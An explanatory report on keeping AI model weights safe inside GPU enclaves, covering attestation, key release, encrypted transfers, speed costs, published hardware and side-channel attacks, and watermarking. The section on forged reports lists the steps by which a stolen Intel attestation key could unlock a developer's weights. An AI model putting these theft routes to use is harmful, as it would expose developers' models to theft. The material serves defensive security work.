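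Gu and colleagues tested how much confidential mode leaves readable by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the H100's 16-megabyte register space. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value that was neither zero nor an error. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 positions, while 99.78% returned zero. Because NVIDIA doesn't publish what its registers do, they could not tell whether any of the 1,042 positions are dangerous, and they called on the company to explain them.

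The GPU also turns most of its memory into a "compute protected region", which the firewall stops the server from reading. Once one of the GPU's computing units has used this region, the hardware stops that unit from accessing any other memory, so a faulty or malicious program on the GPU can't copy the weights directly to an unprotected area. The copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first.

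The GPU protects the weights in this region only by controlling access and does not encrypt them, so anyone who managed to read the memory chips directly would get the weights themselves.

NVIDIA leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted because the memory chips sit in the same sealed package as the processor. A server's main memory comes on removable modules, so an attacker with simple tools can insert a recording device between a module and its socket. To tap the GPU's memory, an attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine wiring, with a high chance of destroying the chip, as Gu and colleagues point out. Leaving the memory unencrypted also helps performance. Once the data is on the GPU, confidential mode slows processing very little, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models in enclaves.

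### Checking the hardware before releasing the key

The virtual machine can't decrypt the developer's weights yet because it doesn't have the key. Before releasing the key, the developer needs evidence about both the GPU and the virtual machine.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or setting. The software that checks it, known as the verifier, takes these steps:

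- It follows the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
- It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
- It checks the signature on the report.
- It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the measurements.

The verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine or on a remote server, such as the one NVIDIA operates. If it runs inside the virtual machine, the developer can rely on the main processor's signed report, which shows whether the machine started with the right software, including the verifier.

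Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, sets out how the key then reaches the enclave:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its signed attestation report.
2. It sends the report to the key management service, along with an encrypted copy of the key for the weights.
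3. The service checks the report against its list of approved software. If the report passes, the service decrypts the weights' key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights' key with its private key, and uses it to decrypt the weights.

All these messages pass through the cloud company's software, which can record or block them but can't read the key. If someone replaced the public key with their own, the signature on the report would no longer match. Replaying an old report would fail too, because the matching private key existed only in an enclave that has since shut down.

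The developer also has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud company's own service is the easiest to set up, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights without an enclave. A developer who runs the service on its own machines avoids this risk, but has to write the code that checks attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong.

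The third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. Such a service is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key whenever they shut down. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key service only when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have little time to request a key, and each request would appear in the logs.

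### Crossing the bus

The weights are now readable inside the virtual machine's memory, but the GPU can't access that memory. To reach the GPU, they have to cross the PCIe bus, which the design treats as untrusted.

While the GPU was starting, it and the driver agreed on a shared secret using the Diffie–Hellman method, which works even if someone records every message. Take a toy version in which arithmetic wraps around at 23 and everyone knows the number 5. The driver secretly picks 3 and sends $5^3 = 125$, which wraps around to 10. The GPU secretly picks 7 and sends $5^7$, which wraps around to 17. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power:

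$$17^3 \equiv 10^7 \equiv 14 \pmod{23}$$

Both now have 14, although neither has sent it. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper has no practical way to find the secret on an ordinary computer. The GPU also has to prove its identity with its certified key, because a dishonest server could otherwise pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU.

The driver and GPU use this secret to derive separate keys for different components, directions of data transfer and kinds of software. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on the H100, 32 of which belong to the copy engines. The GPU gets new keys each time it restarts.

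To send the weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts them in blocks and places each block in a staging buffer, an area of main memory that both the server and GPU can access. A copy engine fetches the block, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region. Gu and colleagues inferred part of this path because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed, but their account agrees with NVIDIA's own in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

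The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines each block $m$ with a stream of random-looking bits that depends on the key $k$ and a counter $n$:

$$c = m \oplus F(k, n)$$

Here ⊕ flips a bit of $m$ wherever the stream has a 1. The sender must never use the same counter value twice with one key, because an eavesdropper could then combine the two encrypted blocks to cancel out the stream and learn how the originals differ. NVIDIA's software increases the counter after each message and replaces the key before the values run out. The counter also prevents an attacker from resending a recorded block, because the receiver will by then expect a different value. Each block also carries a tag that reveals any alteration.

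When the model's software frees some GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite it. When the GPU resets, it deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the server can access it again, so the next customer doesn't find the previous customer's weights.

Gu and colleagues found that some control information still crosses the bus unencrypted. The next section covers this finding and the attacks on these enclaves.

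### Who is kept out and who must be trusted

The design is meant to protect against an attacker who controls nearly everything in the server outside the virtual machine and the GPU, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the small management computer that technicians use to repair servers remotely. The attacker may also swap GPUs between customers, try to install different firmware, or attach recording devices to the PCIe bus or main memory. Confidential mode turns off the chip's debugging port and its performance counters, which measure how busy the chip's parts are and could reveal what it is computing. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special testing mode. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, and a key service should then refuse to release weights to it.

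NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against two kinds of attack. The first is denial of service: the cloud company can always switch the machine off, but this doesn't expose the weights. The second, "sophisticated physical attacks", matters much more. It includes opening the GPU's package, but leaves a lot of room for argument about which other attacks count as sophisticated. Encrypting the bus also doesn't hide the GPU's power use or radio emissions, and the GPU still multiplies by the real weights.

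The developer no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff and software, but must trust several others instead.

Anyone who obtained NVIDIA's signing keys could make malicious firmware look genuine, or a fake GPU look real. The developer also depends on NVIDIA's services for reference values and lists of revoked certificates. Most of the firmware is secret, so outsiders can't check it thoroughly.

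Protecting weights on the GPU depends on the security of the main Intel or AMD processor. The confidential virtual machine running on that processor holds the decrypted weights before the GPU does, and it controls the GPU. A flaw in the processor's protection can therefore expose the weights even if the GPU is secure. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, lists this dependence among the H100's structural limitations.

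The developer's own software inside the enclave has to read the weights to run the model, so it could also leak them. Attestation shows which program started, but not that it has no bugs. If a bug lets a customer take control of the program by sending it an unusual query, that customer can read the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component that the program doesn't need and auditing the rest. They also warn about the computers that turn the source code into a finished program, because an intruder there could add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code. One precaution is a reproducible build, in which separate parties build the program from the same source and check that their results are identical.

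Software that serves a large language model is hard to keep small and thoroughly audited. Fast services usually depend on big packages such as SGLang and vLLM, which bring in a lot of third-party code and change often. A developer who wants to avoid them may have to accept slower software or write its own.

An enclave also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, those servers, and perhaps their backups, contain an unencrypted copy that a thief can steal instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside enclaves too.

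### From one GPU to a whole rack

An enclave has to be large enough to hold the model. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model needs a terabyte of GPU memory, but an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The first version of NVIDIA's technology supported one GPU per virtual machine, so it was of little use for the largest models.

| System | GPUs in one enclave | Links between GPUs | Total GPU memory |
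|---|---|---|---|
| H100, original mode | 1 | None | 80 GB |
| H100, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Not encrypted | 640 GB |
| Blackwell B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | About 1.5 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 | Encrypted | Up to 20.7 TB |

NVIDIA added the Protected PCIe mode to Hopper in a later software release. It gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine and encrypts traffic between them and the main processor. To preserve speed, it does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs, which travels over a fast connection called NVLink. In normal use, this traffic consists mostly of the model's intermediate results, not its weights. But a thief with enough intermediate results can solve for weights, so tapping NVLink might still be worthwhile.

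The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink in hardware, so it is the first GPU generation that can hold a trillion-parameter model with all the links between GPUs protected. Software support came later. Release notes from August 2025 listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai had tested eight together (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

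Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in 2025 that it does. Tinfoil wrote in June 2026 that this memory stays unencrypted and that only main memory, the PCIe bus and NVLink are protected. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't settle the question. They say Blackwell adds NVLink encryption, but also refer in passing to keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory. It is safer for a developer to assume that weights in GPU memory are readable.

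Blackwell chips can also encrypt the PCIe connection itself and give the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's memory, which removes the need for staging buffers. This should be faster and make it less likely that software sends something unencrypted by mistake, but it needs support from the main processor and the operating system. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver still relied on staging buffers when Linux added its first support for the new method in February 2026.

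With Rubin, its newest generation, NVIDIA extends the enclave to a rack of 72 GPUs and their main processors, and encrypts all the links between them. The rack uses NVIDIA's Vera processor, which supports confidential computing. NVIDIA lists no such support for Grace, the processor in its earlier 72-GPU racks, so developers who bought those for their largest models could not use them for confidential computing. *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (CRN Asia, January 2026) reported that Rubin systems would go on sale in the second half of the year. The promise of "near-native performance" comes from NVIDIA itself.

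### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA measured the slowdown from confidential mode on a Blackwell B300 server running a model with 397 billion parameters. Across fourteen combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, confidential mode cut tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises "up to" 98% of normal speed, which only two of the fourteen combinations reached.

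Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off. Judging by their employer's name, they too seem to have an interest in low figures, but they also published some high ones.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on 4 GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on 8 GPUs | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Model on 1 GPU, standard software | 35% to 39% |
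| Model on 1 GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Training on 8 GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large loss with standard software occurs because the server has to send the GPU an encrypted command to start each of the small programs needed for a new token. On a B200, this raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per token, the time per token rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds.

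The remedy is to record the whole series once and then start it with a single command. With this change, confidential mode raised the time per token by only about 4%, from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

Adapted software may not account for all of the improvement in the single-GPU rows of the table. Judging by Asad and Grunseid's list of tests, the high figure appears to come from a model with 8 billion parameters and the low one from a model with 72 billion. The arithmetic for each token takes longer in a larger model, so a fixed delay matters less.

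They also attribute some losses of 30% to 40% to workloads with long prompts and short answers, where the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data in a short time. They describe these losses as avoidable, but a company can't change the workload if its customers need one-word answers about long documents. Using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model reduces the traffic. In one test, four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight, with about half the percentage loss. Training loses more speed because it involves much more communication.

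Loading a model is slower too. The software encrypts data for each GPU on one processor core at a time, which limits the transfer to about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes takes about 18 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs the same model for weeks, but it could be a nuisance for one that often switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study of the H100 in which switching took longer with confidential mode on.

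Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and did not measure the time for attestation or for starting the virtual machine. The overhead could be quite different for a model spread over several servers, or for training on thousands of GPUs. A developer willing to adapt its software can answer queries on a single server with a modest performance loss of a few per cent.

### Protecting weights or protecting users

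The same hardware can keep a developer's weights from the cloud company, or keep a customer's questions from both the developer and the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate goals that a system can pursue alone or together. To protect weights, the developer's key service checks the enclave before releasing a key. To protect questions, the customer's device checks the enclave and then encrypts each question so that only the enclave can read it.

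Many companies care mainly about protecting customers' data. A company that hosts an open-weight model has no weights to hide, but its customers may have medical or legal secrets. These customers may want to inspect the enclave's software to check that it doesn't keep their questions. Developers often prefer to keep this software private, but they can't hide secrets in it because the enclave's program is normally stored unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to put all confidential information in the encrypted weight files and to write the program so that it can load any model.

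Weights need the most protection when a developer sends them to someone else's data centre. Google Cloud offers its closed Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, on Blackwell systems that have confidential computing and that Google doesn't run. NVIDIA presents this as a service for governments, hospitals and banks that can't send their data elsewhere.

Other developers can rent the hardware. By 2025 Microsoft and Google were offering H100s with confidential computing in their clouds, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. In 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Google virtual machines with a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, and called it the first confidential Blackwell service in the cloud. These machines protect weights only if the customer sets up the key release described above.

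Anthropic has been unusually open about wanting confidential computing for its weights. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which introduced the 2025 design guide, puts weight security first among the reasons for adopting it, although the company described itself then as still "researching and building". At a confidential computing conference in June 2026, Anthropic's deputy security chief called the technology "the control that protects the control", arguing that defenders' advantage from AI that finds software bugs would reverse overnight if the model's weights leaked (Clinton, 2026).

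Protecting weights and protecting users' privacy can also support each other. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, points out that if a service keeps its weights and its users' questions in the same enclave, a thief has to break the same protections to get either. A company that builds enclaves to win customers who care about privacy can therefore protect its weights at little extra cost, provided it doesn't leave an unencrypted copy of them elsewhere.

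## How enclaves protecting weights have been attacked

The most damaging attacks on the enclaves described in the last section go through the main processor, not the GPU. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device costing under $1,000 could recover the key used to prove that an Intel processor is genuine. A thief with that key could pass the check that releases the weights. Researchers have also found leaks on the GPU side that reveal some of the chip's activity, but none contains weights.

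### What leaks on the GPU side

The driver manages the GPU by placing commands in a queue in ordinary memory, which the cloud company can read. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) recorded this traffic on an H100 and found that the driver encrypts the commands but leaves their headers readable, along with a table of where each command sits in memory. A header includes the command's place in the sequence and its length. For longer commands, the length is enough to identify the type with high accuracy.

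They also timed 4,394 transfers between the virtual machine and the small processor that manages the GPU. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer. Someone watching the queue could therefore tell large transfers from small ones.

None of this traffic contains weights. It also reveals little about the size of the model, which the cloud company can already estimate from the encrypted files in its storage.

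An attacker can tamper with some signals in the queues as well as read them. The attacker could try to direct the GPU's security processor to a false command, but the processor checks the signature on every command, so this would probably cause a crash. Gu and colleagues are less sure about the signals confirming that the GPU has wiped some memory. An attacker could alter these signals, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain why they are unprotected. The other open question is the 1,042 register positions that stay readable in confidential mode.

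The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. Gu and colleagues conclude in the 2026 conference version of the work that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

Customers who share a GPU may learn more about each other. *PAGE404* (2026) describes attacks between separate partitions of one GPU, which exploit delays when the hardware moves data between memories. A spy in one partition could identify the language model in another with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens it processed to within 4.6 on average. Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to exchange data at 8,100 bits per second. At that rate, a malicious program that already had access to a terabyte of weights would need about 31 years to send them out. A developer who rents whole GPUs,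 as the largest models require, should not be exposed to these attacks.

### How encrypted memory can give away a key

A server's memory chips hold a confidential virtual machine's data only in encrypted form, so someone who records the traffic on the memory bus should learn nothing. But on current Intel and AMD servers, the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the method as

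$$c = P(v \oplus m) \oplus m, \qquad m = T(a)$$

where $v$ is the data, $a$ is its address, and $P$ and $T$ are secret functions. Nothing in the formula changes over time.

Suppose a program writes 0, 0, 7 and 0 to one address, and the encrypted values are K3, K3, Q8 and K3. The attacker cannot decrypt these values but can see that three of the four are equal. If the attacker works out that K3 stands for 0, they can recognise every later 0 at that address.

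Designers can avoid deterministic encryption by mixing in a counter that changes with each write, but the counters take up memory and slow down access. Intel's older enclaves for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up that protection to support a terabyte on servers, according to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues.

Chuang and colleagues used the weakness to recover an Intel attestation key. To sign a report with a private key $d$, the processor picks a new secret number $k$ and calculates

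$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd)$$

Here $h$ is a hash of the report and $r$ is a number derived from $k$. Anyone can see $h$, $r$ and $s$, so anyone who learns $k$ can solve for the private key:

$$d = \frac{sk - h}{r}$$

In a toy version where arithmetic wraps around at 11, let $h = 5$, $r = 3$ and $s = 5$. An attacker who discovers that $k = 3$ calculates $sk - h = 10$, which equals $r$ times the private key. The key is 7, since 3·7 = 21, which wraps around to 10.

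The signing program works through $k$ a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. Because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can match each encrypted entry the program picks to its place in the table, and so recover $k$ piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

The key they recovered is used to certify all of a processor's other attestation keys. With it, they could sign reports describing any software they liked, even on a computer with no enclave. The processor they took it from had "UpToDate" status, Intel's highest level of trust.

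AMD's newest server processors stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, so the researchers read it from the memory bus instead. They recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key.

The attacker needs physical access to the server to attach a device to its memory bus, and control of the operating system to send the enclave's data past that device. Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about fifteen minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post whose author works for a company that builds on enclaves.

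### From a forged report to the weights

A thief who has recovered an Intel attestation key could get past a developer's key service as follows:

1. The thief copies the encrypted weight files from the cloud company's storage.
2. The thief writes a report that describes the developer's approved software, adds a public key of their own and signs the report with the stolen key.
3. The key service finds a valid signature and the right software, so it encrypts the weights' key with the thief's public key.
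4. The thief decrypts the weights and runs the model on an ordinary GPU.

Asking for a second report from the GPU may not help. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. NVIDIA's hardware was working correctly, but the customer relied on the virtual machine to confirm which GPU it was using, and the virtual machine's own report was false. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications without enclave protection, including a language model's user interface. Neither demonstration involved stealing weights, but a key service that relies on the same reports would be vulnerable to the same attack.

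The thief could recover the key from a server they had bought, so physical access does not require breaking into a guarded data centre. The forum post points out that an Intel report from Google's cloud carries no Google signature to show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it at home and produce a report that looks the same. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor running the right software is therefore exposed to anyone who can reach it over the network and has a copy of the encrypted files.

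### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap, one of two related attacks that became public shortly before TEE.fail, came from the same group of researchers and also records encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap recovered the attestation key of Intel's SGX enclaves. TEE.fail extended the method to newer memory and to TDX. TDX matters more than SGX for protecting weights because GPU confidential computing depends on confidential virtual machines, which TDX creates.

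Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of just recording it. Its device makes an enclave address and an attacker address lead to the same place in memory. According to Intel (2025), this lets the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven, the university behind the attack, says that the device cost less than 50 euros and that the attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard.

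| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device does | Records encrypted traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Records encrypted traffic |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a similar attack that the same team published in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM by changing their software. Battering RAM gets past those defences because it redirects addresses while the server is running, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the two attacks.

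Intel says that an optional mode of its newer processors gives additional protection against redirection by checking whether anyone has altered memory. The mode would not detect a device that only records traffic, because such a device alters nothing. Intel has also told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so today's servers will stay vulnerable to TEE.fail as long as they are in use.

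### Building a copy from patterns in encrypted memory

HyperTheft exploits deterministic encryption to copy a model without an attestation key. Yuan and colleagues record only whether two successive writes to the same address give the same encrypted result. Such repeats are common in a neural network because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. Which sums are negative depends on the weights, so the pattern of repeats reveals something about them.

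The pattern contains far too little information to recover individual weights, so the attacker trains a "hyper-network", a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hyper-network compresses the recorded pattern into 64 numbers and expands these into weights for a surrogate model. The attacker trains it on their own models for similar tasks, such as telling apart other pairs of digits. It can then produce a surrogate from the pattern of a model that was not used in training.

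The attacker needs to know the victim model's input type and whether it chooses between categories or predicts a number, but doesn't have to send any queries. One run of the model is enough if it has two categories, while ten categories take at least ten runs.

The table shows the results for ResNet image classifiers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two categories and 10% of the time with ten.

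| Task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 categories | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 categories | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Small photographs, 2 categories | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Photographs, 10 categories, one surrogate | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| Photographs, 10 categories, 21 surrogates voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

An attacker who can query the victim model can also fine-tune one of the surrogates to match the victim's accuracy. This took about 15% as many queries as there were images in the victim's training set, compared with at least 80% for a model trained from scratch.

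These ResNet results come from simulated recordings, because the tool for making real ones did not work with AMD's latest firmware. Yuan and colleagues say the simulation and the tool gave identical results on programs that both could handle. They used a different tool for a larger vision transformer, but recovered only its attention layers and treated the others as public. They did not test a language model.

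Intel's TDX and AMD's newest processors now stop software from reading encrypted memory. The device in TEE.fail bypasses this restriction, but it covers only one of at least sixteen memory channels. Partial coverage might be enough, because HyperTheft still worked when Yuan and colleagues removed 63 of every 64 writes from the recording. Neither group reports combining the two attacks.

HyperTheft gets much less information from a model on an H100, since the GPU does most of the calculation inside its own sealed package. The attack is a greater concern for small models that run entirely on a server's main processor. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to the network's intermediate results, so that equal values rarely occur. They expect this to have little effect on accuracy but had not yet built it.

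### Whose job is it to guard the server?

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix any of these physical attacks. Intel says it disclosed in 2021 that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the newer TEE.fail attack was also out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a mitigation.

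The companies designed these enclaves for data centres and left the operator to keep intruders away from the servers. But many customers use an enclave because they do not want to trust the operator, as Chuang and colleagues point out. A cloud company that wanted to read a developer's weights would have physical access to the servers and control of the operating system, as would a government that could order the company to cooperate. In their account of NVIDIA's design, Gu and colleagues include a malicious cloud administrator with physical access among the attackers that confidential virtual machines are meant to resist. A developer who relies on that description will expect more protection than Intel and AMD promise.

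The forum post argues that a government would rarely need a recording device, because it could quietly compel the cloud company to help. It cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, but these are secret demands for records, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a government could make a company tamper with a customer's server. The post also speculates, without giving evidence, that Intel and AMD may keep copies of their processors' secret keys, which a court could order them to hand over.

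Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the post, thinks it is a mistake to present confidential computing as a way to avoid trusting the host at all. Glaze sees its value in making compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive. This suggests treating an enclave for weights as a way to make theft more expensive and riskier.

The risk of physical attack depends on who runs the data centre. Large cloud companies have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, so an outsider would have great difficulty attaching anything to a server, and even an insider would risk leaving evidence. A developer that sends its model to a customer's own data centre has none of these protections. The customer can open the server in private, as can the operator of a state-owned data centre abroad. There, current enclaves can keep out intruders who attack over the network, but a developer should not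 rely on them against a determined owner.

### Tying the key to known machines

A key service can at least limit which servers it deals with. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors, each in a location that the customer trusts. A key recovered from any other processor would then be useless.

Some cloud companies may not tell customers which processors they use, so researchers have also worked on ways for the operator to vouch for a machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the processor's attestation with a second one that the infrastructure owner controls, such as one from a TPM, a security chip on the server. The researchers built a prototype for Intel TDX.

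Intel has published a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If that processor's key may have been stolen, the operator can reset it, which changes the processor's identifier. Reports forged under the old identifier then no longer match a valid statement. The forum post calls this the most important near-term development, but says the software for it had not yet come out.

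All these measures make security depend on the operator again. They stop a thief who uses their own server, but not an operator who attacks an approved machine and then vouches for it.

### Failures that need no broken hardware

An enclave can also leak information through the way its software uses memory. Intel's SGX does not guarantee that a program's memory accesses stay hidden, and the operating system can see which blocks of memory, called pages, the program uses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that the page accesses of a neural network's non-linear functions can reveal its weights.

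Suppose a function uses one page of code for inputs between −10 and 10, and other pages for larger or smaller numbers. A neuron computes $wx + b$ and passes the result to this function. The attacker varies $x$ and finds that the program switches pages at $x = 2$ and at $x = -3$. So

$$2w + b = 10, \qquad -3w + b = -10$$

and the attacker can solve for $w = 4$ and $b = 2$ without decrypting anything. Programmers can prevent this by writing functions that use the same memory in the same order for every input. Cryptographers have done so for years, but the paper found functions that leak in this way throughout popular machine-learning software. It calls for similar vetting of the code that runs models.

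Other attacks recover the model's architecture, which a thief would also need. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues interrupted an SGX enclave after almost every instruction and timed each one. Different types of layer call different functions, which leave recognisable patterns in the timings. The attack recovered architectures with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library. It works remotely, but the attacker has to control the operating system and know which version of the library the model uses.

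It is unclear how well either method would work against a large language model. As of May 2026, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, nobody had systematically studied what attention and related operations leak when they run inside an enclave. In GPU confidential computing, most of these operations run on the GPU, where the server's operating system cannot observe memory pages in the same way.

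**Weak attestation checks.** A key service has to check more than the signature on an attestation report, because genuine hardware can have known flaws. In February 2025, for example, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls the chip. An attacker could use the weakness to load malicious microcode, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A key service that ignored the microcode version could have released weights to a compromised machine.

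Even a careful check fails if the report leaves something out. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to its private memory. The forum post describes an attack called BadAML that exploits these tables, and the company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. If the report doesn't cover the tables, it looks the same whether or not they are malicious. The post adds that Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer cannot tell which ones are safe.

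On Microsoft's Azure, the processor's report covers a layer of Microsoft's software that runs beneath the customer's operating system. A separate, virtual security chip records how the customer's system started. A developer that checks only the processor's report confirms that Microsoft's code is genuine but learns nothing about the program that will receive the weights.

An insider who can approve new code can steal the weights. When the developer updates its program, someone has to add the new version's hash to the key service's approved list. That person could approve a version that decrypts the weights and copies them to an ordinary disk, and the attestation report would still be accurate and every check would pass. The forum post describes a similar risk at the cloud company, where one insider with enough access could tamper with the firmware as the company builds it.

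A developer can require several people to inspect and approve each new version, but reviewers under pressure to release an update could easily miss a few harmful lines in packages as large as vLLM or SGLang.

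## Marking weights so that a stolen copy can be recognised

Marking weights helps an owner argue, perhaps in court or to a hosting site, that a suspect model derives from theirs, but it does not stop a thief from running the stolen copy. Some marks also show which recipient leaked the model.

### What a mark has to do

By their own account, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to put a watermark into a neural network. They required the following:

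- The marked model works as well as an unmarked one.
- The mark survives changes such as fine-tuning and compression.
- Outsiders cannot find, read or alter it.
- It holds enough information, for example to give every recipient a different mark.
- The owner can insert and read it quickly.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, say that nobody should be able to forge a mark. An unrelated model should also almost never match the mark by chance. A longer mark produces fewer chance matches but usually disturbs the model more.

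### Patterns in the weights

To read the 2017 watermark, the owner multiplies the weights $w$ of one layer by a secret table of random numbers, $X$, which has one row for each bit of the mark. Bit $j$ is 1 if

$$\sum_i X_{ji}w_i \ge 0$$

and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and the first two rows of $X$ are (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 3). The sums are 1.1 and −0.1, so the bits are 1 and 0. If the owner wants both bits to be 1, changing the weights slightly to (0.35, −0.25, 0.25) gives sums of 1.1 and 0.15.

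The owner makes these changes during training, which normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss $E_0$, a measure of the model's errors at its task. Uchida and colleagues add a second loss for errors in the mark:

$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_R, \qquad E_R = -\sum_j \bigl[b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\bigr]$$

Here $b_j$ is the $j$-th bit of the owner's mark, $y_j$ is the $j$-th sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much $E_R$ adds to the training loss. $E_R$ is small when every sum has the right sign and is far from zero.

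A large network has many almost equally good settings of its weights, so training can usually find one that also contains the mark. An image classifier with a 256-bit mark had an error rate of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without it. When the mark was added to a finished model without also training the model on its task, the error rate had risen to 10.6% by the time every bit was readable. The number of bits a layer can hold is also limited. Putting 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 usable values raised the error rate to 8.9%.

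### Marking a finished model

Giving each recipient a different mark this way means training the model again for each one, which is expensive for a large language model. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) avoids this training by changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same. For example, the neurons in a layer can be reordered so that their order encodes a message.

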